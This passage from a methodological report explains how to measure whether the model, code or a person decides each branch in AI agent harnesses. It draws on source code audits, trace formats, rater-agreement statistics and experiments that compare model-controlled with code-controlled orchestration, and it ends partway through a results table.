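The last row shows how little one can learn about a finished system from the documentation. Suppose two companies use the same release of OpenAI's kit to send support tickets to three specialist agents. In one system, a first agent can hand off to any of the three, so the model picks. In the other, code reads the product name from the ticket form and starts the matching specialist. Over 100 tickets, the model decides 100 routing branches in the first system and none in the second. If a third company had a model label each ticket and then routed on the label, the routing would look code-directed in the source code, although the model decides the branch.

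The audit's other columns reveal even less about control flow. As Krishnamaneni notes, a supervisor can follow fixed transitions or choose the next step based on the current run, so a diagram of which agent reports to which doesn't show what decides the next step. The audit records support "at the interface level", which means that a feature exists but not that anyone uses it or that it works well. It also found that Microsoft has archived AutoGen and directs new projects to a successor, so even a fully documented feature may not be developed further.

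### What to pin besides the code

Rombaut pinned each agent to a commit, which identifies one exact state of the code, because several of the agents were changing during the study. For some products, the commit doesn't determine all of the agent's behavior. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenAI delivers much of Codex's behavior from a server, including its prompts and the choice between two sets of subagent tools. OpenAI can therefore change Codex's score on a row of the score sheet without releasing a new version. Mistral Vibe picks its prompt from several variants through an experimentation service, so two users of the same release may get different instructions. Whoever scores the framework should save these settings on the day of scoring and store them with the commit.

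The list of tools can be just as unstable. Rombaut found that Codex rebuilds it before every model request, and that Gemini CLI can run an outside program to extend it. In these cases the source code shows how the harness collects the options but not what they are, so the options field should read "assembled at run time".

Claude Code is harder to score because Anthropic distributes it without readable source code, which is why Rombaut left it out. Barbaste and colleagues read a source snapshot that had circulated in March 2026 and warn that the version on sale in July may differ. It does differ in at least one respect, because Anthropic added dynamic workflows in late May. A score based on the snapshot would miss this feature, which lets the model write the coordination itself. The current documentation is probably a better basis for the list of features, with the snapshot as a guide to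 how the older ones work.

### Defaults and hidden limits

A feature can be present in the code but switched off for nearly all users. Barbaste and colleagues describe several such cases in harnesses, and Cihon and colleagues describe one in AutoGen.

| System | Feature | As shipped | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | A subagent starts further subagents | Off | A setting for each agent, after which there is no depth limit |
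| Hermes | A subagent starts further subagents | Off | A special role plus a depth setting |
| Hermes | Code halts a run after repeated identical failures | Off, with warnings only | A setting |
| Pi | The model starts a subagent | Not available | An extension |
| AutoGen | Model-written code runs outside a container | Off | A setting |

OpenCode's subagents would be scored as able to delegate without limit based on its list of capabilities, but as unable to delegate at all based on how it is installed. The score sheet should include both scores in separate columns.

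Limits of this kind changed the findings of the largest study, *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Hu, 2026), which analyzed 70 projects from a list fixed on March 23, 2026. Several projects seemed at first to let agents start further agents to any depth, but their code contained depth limits or checks that prevent recursion.

Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications that use AutoGen on five attributes. Five of the applications were among the most popular, and the other five were chosen for their significance. A setting or another sign in the code determines the level of each attribute.

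| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Code execution off | Off, but the prompt tells the agent to execute functions | Code execution not switched off |
| Environment | Inside a container, no browser settings | Inside a container, with browser settings | No container |
| Orchestration | One round of conversation at most | Several rounds, up to a limit | No limit set |
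| Human involvement | Agent consults the user at every step | Agent consults the user about stopping, or settings are mixed | Agent never consults the user |
| Observability | A display for users | Logs | No logs |

Two applications scored lowest on orchestration, five scored in the middle and three scored highest. These scores don't directly measure how much of the control flow the model decides, because the orchestration flag measures whether there is a guard, such as a round limit. A group of agents that speak in a fixed rotation with no round limit would score highest even though the model never picks a speaker, while a group in which the model picks every speaker for up to 50 rounds would score only in the middle. To adapt the method, a measurer would add a flag for how the application selects the next speaker.

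Another weakness of the "no limit set" flag is that the framework may apply a default limit when the developer omits the setting. The reader therefore has to check the default in the framework's code as well as the setting in the application's code.

Cihon and colleagues report that developers mostly kept AutoGen's defaults, and name Composio as an exception because it consistently ran code outside a container. If this held generally, a framework's defaults would predict how its applications behave. But seven of the ten applications they scored got the highest score on environment, which is assigned when the container is switched off, a non-default setting. The claim seems safer for the settings on human involvement, where Cihon and colleagues make it most directly.

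### Tracing the main loop

The documentation and settings give a list of features. The main loop shows which of them a run can reach and what each branch reads. The research agent Ark is good practice because *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* prints its entire loop, slightly condensed here:

```
for iteration in 1 to MAX_ITERATIONS:
    request = get_next_tool_request(config, memory)
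    if request.name == "finish":
        output = handle_finish(config, memory, iteration, request)
        if output is None: continue
        return success(output)
    result = run_tool(request, config)
    memory.append(iteration, request, result)
return max_iterations_reached
```

The loop contains two "if" statements, and neither shows what decides its outcome. The reader has to open the two helper functions to see that the model proposes to finish and that code can block this. In a large harness, a helper may call other helpers across many files, and the reader has to follow the calls until they reach a model's reply, a rule in code or a person's answer.

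Ark's instructions to the model run to 33 lines, more than the loop. One rule tells the model to read a file before changing it, which the developer added after the model had patched files it had never read. Unless code also enforces such a rule, the model decides whether to follow it, and the sheet should record that decision as the model's, although a reader could easily mistake the rule for a branch in code.

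Each entry in Rombaut's template has an observation of what the code does, a classification, and a file and line number at the pinned commit, so a reader can accept the observation and dispute the classification. One classification open to dispute is that of Moatless Tools, one of the nine agents that Rombaut calls model-driven. Depending on its configuration, it can run in an ordinary loop or in a tree search. In the tree search, the harness keeps many partial attempts, an evaluator scores them between -100 and 100, and a search algorithm uses the scores and the number of earlier visits to choose which attempt to extend. Because code can pick the attempt, even though the model picks the action within it, "model-driven" fits the tree search less well than the ordinary loop, and Moatless Tools needs a score for each configuration.

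### Four readings of source code

Nine of the 13 coding agents in Rombaut's sample (about 70%) are model-driven, but that share is not a reliable estimate for the market. Rombaut started with 22 candidates and removed near-duplicates so that the sample would cover different designs. If most agents on the market are similar model-driven loops, removing the duplicates understates how common they are. The sample also excludes products without public source code, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot Workspace and Claude Code.

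Rombaut worked alone and used AI assistants to navigate the code and trace calls. Rombaut later checked 296 claims against the code, confirming 267, correcting 19 (mostly line numbers) and accepting ten as minor simplifications. That error rate is low, but the check was not independent. The paper still counts eight agents with a plain "while" loop in one sentence and lists seven in the table, an inconsistency a second reader would probably have caught.

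Hu's sample of 70 projects is the largest. Of these, 21 (30%) have no subagents, so the model can't delegate. Another 12 let the model delegate through a tool call, 13 have a coordinator with workers, and nine allow several levels of delegation. The remaining 15 use simpler or less centralized arrangements. These counts show where delegation is possible, but not always whether the model decides to start a subagent, because a project can run several agents in a fixed order.

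Hu's figures on orchestration are less useful. Hu classifies 45% of the projects as imperative, 25% as declarative and 30% as event-driven, but imperative code can leave every choice to the model, as the "while" loops in coding agents showed. The percentages can't be exact, because no whole number of projects out of 70 rounds to 45% or to 25%. Hu also reports that 89% of the projects combine container isolation with policy-based security but that only 31% use containers, which is impossible. I would rely only on the counts of subagent designs, which add up.

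AI agents also did much of Hu's preliminary reading under written instructions, and people checked the evidence before assigning codes. Three projects in the study lacked ordinary public source code. One was the leaked Claude Code snapshot, and another was Codex. Hu inferred Codex's design from published descriptions, although Rombaut and Barbaste's team could read its source code.

None of the eleven harnesses runs its agent on a general-purpose framework. Barbaste and colleagues established this by searching about four million lines of code for imports of LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen, CrewAI and similar libraries, and by inspecting the lists of outside software that each harness depends on. The closest cases are Aider, which can install a framework to search its own help pages, and OpenCode, which uses a third-party kit to communicate with models. A score sheet for LangGraph would therefore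 describe none of these eleven products, and each harness has to be scored directly. Prometheus, by contrast, runs on LangGraph, and all ten applications in the AutoGen study use AutoGen because the study included only applications that do.

| Study | Sample | Main weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Cihon and colleagues | Ten AutoGen applications | Small sample, all open source, on a framework that Microsoft has since archived |
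| Rombaut | 13 coding agents | One author, AI-assisted reading, open source only |
| Hu | 70 projects | AI-assisted reading, mostly open source, some inconsistent figures |
| Barbaste and colleagues | Eleven harnesses | A circulated snapshot for Claude Code, and errors in the April edition |

The studies also overlap, so their labels can be roughly checked against each other. Hu classes OpenHands as event-driven, meaning that it coordinates agents without a central orchestrator. Rombaut describes a parent controller in OpenHands that creates a child controller and forwards events to it, which sounds fairly centralized. The descriptions can both be accurate, because the parent starts the work and events carry the messages. They disagree because the event-driven category combines how agents communicate with which component is in charge. A scoring sheet with a separate field for each would avoid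 the disagreement.

### How far raters agree

Two raters who fill in the same sheet will agree on some rows by luck, especially if nearly every row has the same answer. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, P, with the agreement expected by chance, C:

```
kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C)
```

P is the share of rater pairs that gave the same score, averaged over the items. C is the sum of the squares of each score's share of all ratings. If half the scores are "low" and half are "high", C is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

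Three raters scored the applications for Cihon and colleagues. Their kappa was 0.64 overall and ranged by attribute from 0.30 for actions to 0.67 for orchestration. Cihon and colleagues attribute the low agreement on actions to developers adding their own tools or a second framework, neither of which appears in the AutoGen settings.

That explanation is plausible, but there is another. Eight of the ten applications had the highest score on actions and none had the lowest, so raters would often have agreed by chance. If the individual scores were spread like the final ones, the formula can be run backwards to estimate how often the raters agreed:

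| Attribute | Applications at low / middle / high | Kappa | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 80% |
| Human involvement | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 78% |

For orchestration, C is 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3², or 0.38, and P is 0.38 + 0.67 × 0.62, or about 0.80. For actions, C is 0.68 and P is 0.78. On this estimate, the raters agreed about equally often on the two attributes, with a difference of less than one pair of scores out of 30. The low kappa for actions would then mainly mean that the sample had too little variety to show whether raters can tell the levels apart. The raters seem to have actually disagreed most on observability, perhaps because it was hard to separate logs for developers from information that users can follow.

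Hu reports raw agreement instead. People rechecked 15 of the 70 projects and initially agreed on 94% of the fields. How good that is depends on how often they would agree by chance, which varies by field. For the subagent design, with eight well-used categories, chance agreement is only 18%, so 94% would mean a kappa of 0.93. For a yes/no field in which 5% of projects have the feature, chance agreement is about 90%, and 94% would mean a kappa of only 0.37. Because a single average hides this difference, it is better to publish raw agreement, kappa and the spread of scores for each field, which takes one small table.

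Agreement between raters is also informative only if they work independently. If both ask the same AI assistant to find the routing code and it misses a file, their score sheets will agree but share the same omission. One rater should trace the loop without an assistant, or at least with a different one.

Raters can also agree on a score that breaks their own rule. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team and GraphRAG as each having one agent that involves a person and others that don't. Their rule puts such mixtures in the middle level for human involvement, but the raters finally scored Dream Team at the highest level and GraphRAG at the lowest. Even the middle level would have described these applications poorly, because it averages over agents with different settings. The raters could have recorded both settings by giving each agent its own row.

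### Why one survey can't show a trend

In early 2025, three of ten AutoGen applications (30%) had no limit on their interactions. In 2026, nine of 13 coding agents (69%) were model-driven. These percentages don't show a trend, because the two studies covered different kinds of software, and one recorded whether a conversation has a limit while the other recorded what picks the next step.

Sorting the agents within one survey by age doesn't work either. Rombaut's 13 agents first appeared between June 2023 and March 2025, but Rombaut examined each at a much later commit. An agent from 2023 may have gained most of its model-driven features since then. Samples of popular agents are also biased because they omit designs that developers abandoned.

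A better method is to score several dated releases of one framework, such as the last release of each quarter. The raters should apply the same rules to every release and see the releases in random order, without dates where possible, so that expecting autonomy to grow doesn't affect their scores. If they revise a rule, they have to rescore the releases they scored under the old one. They also need to match renamed settings across releases so that they don't mistake them for new features.

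The results should report changes to a framework's existing routing features separately from the addition of new ones. Suppose the model decided four of a framework's eight routing features by default in January and seven of twelve in July, raising its share from 50% to 58%. If the original eight are unchanged and three of the four new features default to the model, an application written in January that uses none of the new features works as before. If the developers had instead switched an old feature from code to the model, that application could behave differently as soon as its owner upgraded.

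AutoGen would be a convenient first case because Cihon and colleagues have published flags for it and its history is complete now that Microsoft has archived it. Scoring it could show how one framework developed until then, but not what developers are adopting now. Work on coding agents could start from Rombaut's commits and line numbers, and Rombaut proposes repeating the analysis on later versions.

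### What changed in one quarter

Barbaste and colleagues have come closest so far to a rescoring. They compared their saved April 2026 copies of eight harnesses with the July releases. For one of the eight, Claude Code, they had no source code later than March, so they could detect changes in at most seven.

Codex is the clearest case of a harness gaining structure. Barbaste and colleagues describe an earlier version that left the model to organize the work and relied on the operating system for safety. By July they found a selector with a planning mode, predefined roles for subagents, controls on how deeply subagents can nest, and Guardian, a model that reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. The first three are structure that people wrote in advance, but Guardian moves a veto from a person to a model.

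Some of these features may be older than the comparison suggests. Rombaut studied Codex at about the time of the April edition and already found a limit on nesting depth and a Guardian model, which scored the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100 and blocked calls above 80. Either OpenAI added both features in the short time between the two copies, or the April edition omitted them. The mode selector and the predefined roles are therefore better evidence of change during the quarter.

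The April edition contained misreadings. It presented Codex's rules for permitted commands in the wrong configuration language, and the authors now say the language was the same all along. They also note that a memory feature in OpenClaw was already in the release they read in April. Without these corrections, both would have looked like changes. Anyone comparing releases should check the old code, rather than rely on the old notes, whenever a feature seems to have appeared.

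Other harnesses have changed in different directions. Mistral Vibe's planning mode used to rely on instructions in the prompt. Code now restricts the model to writing a single plan file and requires a review before the model can edit anything else. Version 2.4 of mini-swe-agent added two more guards, a time limit and a cap on consecutive badly formatted replies. In OpenHands, by contrast, the model gained options. It could previously delegate to one subagent at a time, and can now run several at once and let them start their own.

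OpenHands also added a feature in which a separate model evaluates the run when the agent finishes, and either ends it or sends the agent back to work. The final decision to stop is still made by a model, but no longer by the one doing the work. A score sheet that records only "model" or "code" would not show this change, so it should also name the model.

Barbaste and colleagues describe these changes but don't count branches, so their comparison can't show whether the model's share of control flow rose or fell overall. It also covers only two dates, too few to distinguish a lasting trend from a single redesign such as the one in OpenHands. Scoring the October releases on the same sheet would be a first step toward filling these gaps.

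## Measuring from traces of real runs

Traces are needed to find out which branches an agent's runs reach and how often, because source code shows only which branches are possible. Traces also exist for some closed-source products, such as Claude Code.

### What a trace has to contain

To attribute one branch, a measurer needs five pieces of information:

- the options that were open, such as the list of tools the harness sent to the model
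- the option taken
- the settler
- the parent run, if another agent started this one
- any approval or refusal, and who gave it

The options matter because a call the model chose and a call the harness required can look the same in a log. Suppose the model calls `run_tests` after an edit. The model chose that step if the harness offered five tools, but not if the harness offered only `run_tests` and required a call.

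Logs also tend to overstate the model's share of branches. Harnesses usually log every model call, but an ordinary "if" leaves no entry unless a programmer adds one. In the support system that sorts tickets into four queues, the log would show the model's choice of queue but not the check for a paying customer. Over 100 tickets, a count of logged events would attribute 100 of 100 branches to the model, when the correct figure is 100 of 200.

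### What current formats record

The nearest thing to a shared format is OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that started it. The agent conventions define spans for creating or invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and running a tool, but not for a branch in code or a person's approval. Developers who want those in the trace have to add them.

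| What attribution needs | Where the conventions put it | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A list of tools on the model call | The whole list, since recording it is optional, and any options that only code can pick |
| Option taken | The tool span, which includes the tool's name | A decision to stop, which the reader has to infer from the model's last reply |
| Settler | No span of its own | Code's decisions |
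| Parent run | Links between spans | Subagents whose harness did not pass the link on |
| Approval | No span of its own | The request, the answer and the person |

OpenTelemetry defines the optional list of tools in a companion document, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.38 added tool definitions and version 1.41 added workflow spans. But OpenTelemetry tells software that used version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless the user sets an environment variable, so a recently updated agent can still produce traces with no list of tools. The conventions are also still marked "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Moved* says they now have their own repository. Whoever collects traces should save the version of the conventions with them.

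Companies' own records fill some of these gaps. OpenAI's subagent entries and Anthropic's `caller` field identify the parent, and Claude Code's labels for computed prompts help fill in the author field.

The options that the model considered are different from the options that the harness offered. *Atlas* (2026) presents a viewer that draws each long research run as a tree, with separate branches for the paths the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out, and the recorded reason for ruling out each path it closed. The tree makes it much easier to find decisions worth reviewing, but it presumably can't include alternatives that left no record. A tool that the model had but never mentioned would be missing from the tree, even though it belongs in the options field.

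### Coding a trace

With the traces saved, a measurer can turn events into branches in five steps:

1. Map each event to a common list of actions.
2. Join each subagent's trace to its parent's.
3. Match each event to a branch point in the version of the code that ran.
4. Label the settler and the author, and apply the counting rule for guards.
5. Have two people label the same sample separately, and publish how far they agree.

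The common list is necessary because harnesses log the same act under different names. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) needed 45 parsers to read the logs of 43 coding-agent frameworks, their term for harnesses. They classed both a `grep` shell command and a call to a special code-search tool as exploration. Their six categories would need changes to measure control flow. For example, "utility" includes both submitting the finished work and installing packages, but only submitting ends the run.

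Exclusions need the same care. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) left out the 8.3% of actions that fit none of its eight categories, including the internal state changes of an agent called RepairAgent. Leaving these out made sense for a study of debugging habits, but a study of control flow has to keep state changes.

For the second step, the harness has to record the links while the agents run. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent record the span for starting a subagent, and that each subagent record its own model and tool calls under its own name. If two subagents share a name, or one has no name, a measurer may be unable to tell which subagent made which choices.

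The third step guards against taking a log's labels literally. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) prints part of a trace from AutoCodeRover in which one message with the role "user" lists the search functions the model may call. The harness wrote that message, so labeling settlers and authors by role would wrongly credit a user with text from the code. Rombaut gives another reason to read the code: a trace with few steps could come from an efficient search or from a low step limit.

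Here is how part of a run might look after the fourth step. The user has asked an agent to fix a login bug.

| Logged event | Action | Settler | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model searches the project for "session" | Search | Model | A person |
| The model starts a subagent | Delegate | Model | A person |
| The subagent opens a file | Read | Model | A person |
| The subagent returns its report | Stop | Model | A person |
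| The model asks to publish its change | Publish | Model | A person |
| The user refuses | Approve or refuse | A person | A person |
| The run reaches its cost limit | Stop | Code | A person |

The model decided five of these seven branches, or 71%. If the log had left out the subagent's events, the refusal, and the limit, only three branches would remain and the model's share would be 100%.

These labels record what decided a branch, not whether the choice was good. Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, propose using traces to select consequential decisions for closer review, but warn that traces alone do not show that a decision was justified.

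On the fifth step, Ma and colleagues report a kappa above 0.85 between their classifier and manual labels on 500 turns from five frameworks. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, checked their parser on 500 events against labels from a panel of six language models, keeping only labels on which at least five models agreed. The parser matched 82.4% of these labels for main actions and 68.8% for the type of file change. The true figure for main actions could be lower, because the rule dropped the 6% of events on which the panel disagreed, and those were probably the hard ones.

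A larger sample does not reduce labeling error. If the model decides 90% of branches and the labeler gets 5% wrong in each direction, the measured share will be 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or 86%. The sample for checking agreement should also cover every harness in the study, since a parser can work well on most logs but fail on those from one harness. Ma and colleagues found one configuration in which 65% of actions were labeled "unknown", compared with a median of 0.4%.

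### Three early studies

The best-known trace studies of coding agents date from 2025. They used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are long out of date, so their numbers are now mostly of historical interest. Their methods are still useful for attributing branches.

In a paper whose final version appeared in October 2026, Ceka and colleagues followed five agents through the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked. A language model summarized each step. People then corrected the summaries, merged steps that served the same purpose, and checked the result against the agents' source code and documentation. A third reviewer resolved disagreements. This produced a graph of decision pathways, in which nodes are actions and edges are moves from one action to the next.

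The number on each edge is the number of agents that make the move. A move that one agent makes once in 500 tasks therefore counts as much as a move it makes in every task. The eight edges into "special commands/APIs" show that there are eight ways to reach that node, not that agents reach it often, although Ceka and colleagues describe nodes with many incoming edges as frequently visited. Calculating a model share from this graph would require adding to each edge the number of visits and what decided the move.

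Bouzenia and Pradel examined 40 runs from each of RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands, with 2,822 iterations in total. They labeled whether each action matched the thought the model wrote just before it. In one mismatch, RepairAgent had a plausible fix and set out to refine it, but suggested an empty fix. The right patch was available at iteration 6, but the run went on to iteration 38.

| Agent | Mismatches in successful runs | Mismatches in failed runs |
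|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 4.8% |

The contrast for AutoCodeRover is weaker than it looks. About ten of its sampled runs succeeded, and its runs averaged six iterations, so there were only about 60 chances to see a mismatch. If the true rate were 4.8% per iteration, a sample of that size would still contain no mismatch about one time in 20. RepairAgent had a mismatch in one of 10 successful runs and 12 of 30 failed ones, but its failed runs were almost twice as long, so they had more chances for a mismatch.

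Rare as they are, mismatches are a reason to label branches by the action and not by the thought before it.

### Are failed runs longer?

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared successful and failed runs of three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were longer in all six comparisons, by between 12.6% and 82.5%. These are the average lengths on SWE-bench Verified, where a step is a thought, an action or a result:

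| Agent | Model | Steps in successful runs | Steps in failed runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54 | 99 | 82.5% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 152 | 180 | 18.5% |
| Prometheus | Devstral Medium | 147 | 221 | 50.7% |

Limits in the harness probably explain part of this. An agent that checks its work can stop when the bug is fixed, but if it never fixes the bug, it may continue until code ends the run. RepairAgent's failed runs in Bouzenia and Pradel's sample averaged 40 iterations, which is its limit, while its successful runs averaged 22. The longest OpenHands runs in Majgaonkar's data have 297 steps, which fits a limit of 100 iterations with three steps each. So in failed runs, code often makes the final decision to stop instead of the model, and a table of average lengths doesn't show this difference.

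Hard tasks are another part of the explanation. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyzed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. The result reversed when the paper compared different agents on the same task. Across the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6.

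Both results are correct. An agent takes more steps on a hard task and is more likely to fail it, but on any given task, the agents that succeed tend to work longer than those that fail. The second comparison is also confounded, because the agents that solve a task are stronger on average. Neither comparison supports Majgaonkar and colleagues' suggestion to save computation by stopping a run merely because it has become long.

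Run length also affects model share directly. Suppose ten successful runs have 20 branches each, of which the model decides 60%, and ten failed runs have 60 branches each, of which it decides 90%. Pooling all the branches gives 660 out of 800, or 82.5%, which describes the typical branch. Averaging the 20 runs gives 75%, which describes the typical run. Anyone reporting model share has to say which figure they are using.

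### Was it the harness or the model?

Each agent in the table of run lengths used a different model, so the data cannot show whether the harness or the model caused SWE-agent to take almost three times as many steps as OpenHands in its successful runs. Rombaut makes this objection to Majgaonkar's study and to Bouzenia and Pradel's. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that the different models complicate comparison.

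Ceka and colleagues largely avoided the problem because four of their agents ran on the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the 424 tasks for which all four produced a patch, patches averaged 22 lines for Agentless, 23 for AutoCodeRover, 102 for SWE-agent and 474 for OpenHands. These differences therefore come from the harnesses and their settings. The two agents with short patches are also the two whose developers fixed the order of the phases. However, patch length describes what the model wrote, so it shows only indirectly how the harness affected the path the model took.

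Ma and colleagues separated the model's influence from the framework's on a larger scale, using 64,380 existing SWE-bench runs from 126 combinations of model and framework. One part of the data covers three models, each run in six to eight frameworks, and the other covers 33 models, all run on mini-swe-agent. With the model held fixed, the framework explained a large part of the variance in features of the runs, such as the proportion of actions spent exploring. The median share across features was 78% for Claude 4 Sonnet, 56% for GPT-4o and 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

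Ma and colleagues report that the framework explains 64% of the variance between configurations in how strongly a low average number of turns goes together with success, while the model family explains 10%. These figures do not describe variance in the number of turns itself. With 43 frameworks and at most 119 usable configurations, a statistical model can fit a good deal of noise. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the framework labels at random, the labels still explained 33% of the variance on average. Their conclusion about the number of turns holds up in this test, but for six of the 13 features they examined, the framework did no better than chance.

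Mehtiyev and Assunção concluded that the model matters more than the framework after comparing which tasks pairs of agents solved. Pairs with the same model and different frameworks had the same outcome on 71% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for pairs with the same framework and different models. Differences in success rate account for much of that gap. For example, two of the SWE-agent configurations solved 15.1% and 66.6% of the tasks, so they could have agreed on at most 48.5%, however similar their behavior was.

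The two conclusions are compatible, since which tasks an agent solves may depend mostly on the model and the route it takes mostly on the harness. Ma and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to measuring control flow, which concerns the route.

The most recent data, from Badertdinov and Golubev, cover 143,209 runs from 125 configurations, with models up to Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a panel of 110 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 at high reasoning effort averaged 33.2 actions in a generic harness similar to SWE-agent and 39.8 in Claude Code, 20% more. But within Claude Code, raising the effort setting from low to extra high increased the same model's average from 31.3 actions to 54.4. Someone who compared two harnesses and overlooked the effort setting could easily mistake its effect for the harness's.

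The choice of tools depends even more on the harness. In the generic harness, Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the harness's own editing tool and most of the others through shell commands or scripts. In Claude Code, it made 92% of its edits with the harness's own tool.

Newer models can also do more per action. GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task in the generic harness and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8, while the share of edits made through short Python scripts rose from 55% to 72%. Fewer logged actions therefore do not mean that the model decides less, because each script may contain branches, and finding them requires parsing the script.

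A fair comparison needs the same tasks and the same effort setting. It should preferably run at least two models in each of two harnesses, because a harness can matter more for some models than for others. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate by 19.4 percentage points and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 3.8. Even this design does not show which part of a harness caused a difference, because tools, prompts and settings all change together, as Ma and colleagues point out.

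### How many runs are enough?

Suppose someone labels the branches in 50 runs, with 40 branches each, and finds that the model decided 60% of the 2,000 branches. If the branches were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 2000), or about 2 percentage points.

They are not independent, because branches in the same run share a task and a history. If the model starts a long search early on, for example, many of the later branches will be model choices too. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike two branches from the same run are than two branches from different runs. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if every branch in a run has the same label. With N branches in total and m in each run, the number of independent branches that would carry the same information is

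```
effective sample  =  N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)
                  =  2000 / (1 + 39 × 0.1)
                  =  2000 / 4.9
                  =  408
```

for a correlation of 0.1. The margin of error is then 4.8 points, more than twice the first figure.

Longer runs add little to the effective sample. Fifty runs of 400 branches would give 20,000 events but an effective sample of only 489, and with this correlation, the effective sample from 50 runs could not exceed 500 at any run length. Coding 500 runs of 40 branches would also give 20,000 events, but with an effective sample of about 4,080.

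Resampling whole runs accounts for ρ, so in practice the measurer doesn't have to estimate it. The measurer draws 50 runs at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and calculates the share. After a few thousand draws, the range containing the middle 95% of the results is the margin of error. Each subagent's branches have to stay with the parent run because they are part of the same history. If the data include several runs of each task, the measurer should draw tasks instead and include all the runs of each one, because runs of the same task also resemble each other.

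This calculation accounts only for random sampling error. Fifty runs on bugs in a single Python project would give a reasonably small margin of error for that project, but they would not show how the agent handles customer emails.

### When repeated runs differ

Repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often take different paths, and these differences are easy to overinterpret. Badertdinov and Golubev measured how often chance alone makes one agent look like two different agents. They randomly split repeated runs of the same configuration into halves, with two runs per task in each, and compared the halves on six measures, including the number of actions, the proportion spent exploring and the number of test runs.

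| Measures that differed | Halves of the same configuration | Different models with similar success rates |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30.5% | 100% |
| At least two | 6.4% | 100% |
| At least three | 0.8% | 96.7% |

In the last column, both agents in each pair used the same harness. The 30.5% is about what one should expect from testing six measures at once. If each measure had a 5% chance of a false positive and the six were independent, at least one would give a false positive in 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of comparisons. Someone who tries several measures and publishes the one that differs will therefore often report a difference even when comparing an agent with itself.

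Whole paths are even more sensitive to occasional deviations. Suppose a model picks its usual option 95% of the time at each of 40 branches. Only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of its runs will follow the usual path throughout. Someone who compared complete paths would conclude that the agent is erratic, although it rarely departs from its usual choice at any given branch.

Repeated runs can still give an idea of how many decision paths remain unseen. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, defines a decision path as the sequence of actions and tools in a trace. It estimates the total number of paths with a formula ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If d is the number of distinct paths, f₁ the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the estimate is d + f₁²/(2f₂). Suppose 20 runs produce nine distinct paths, of which one appears ten times, two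 appear twice and six appear once. The estimate is 9 + 36/4, or 18 paths, so the runs have shown about half of them. For a long run in an open-ended loop, where almost every path is new, f₂ will be close to zero and the formula stops being useful.

Variation between runs does not show that the model chose the branch where they differ. Agentless, a fixed pipeline, may get a usable reproduction test in one run and none in the next. The code that checks whether a test exists then takes a different branch, so the path changes even though the model does not decide the order of the stages. An external change, such as a web page failing to load, can have the same effect.

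When two traces differ, the first difference is the useful one to examine. If the model received the same text in both runs but called different tools, the model decided that branch differently. If a test result or web page differed first, that difference caused the split, and the measurer has to check whether earlier model output produced it. Later events should not count as further differences, because two runs that diverge at the fifth step may have nothing in common for the next 35 steps.

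## Testing whether the model's choices change the result

Model share gives a choice between two equivalent search commands the same weight as a decision to issue a refund. Weighting by entropy doesn't fix this, because entropy measures how much the choices vary, not what they lead to. Finding out which choices matter requires an experiment that changes either the decision-maker or the decision and compares the results.

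### Changing who orders the steps

The most direct experiment is to run the same tasks with the same model and tools, once with code ordering the steps and once with the model ordering them. Lwin and Kumar did this in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, using 382 programs from a standard COBOL test suite, which average about 1,200 lines. Under code control, a fixed pipeline applied the model's edits, validated them and ran the tests, with preset rules for retries. Under model control, the model chose among six tools and decided how to respond to failures and when to stop. The prompts were identical in both conditions, so the model had to work out a sensible order itself when it was in control.

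| Model | Who orders the steps | Tests matched, on average | Runs that pass every test | Tests matched in a program's worst runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
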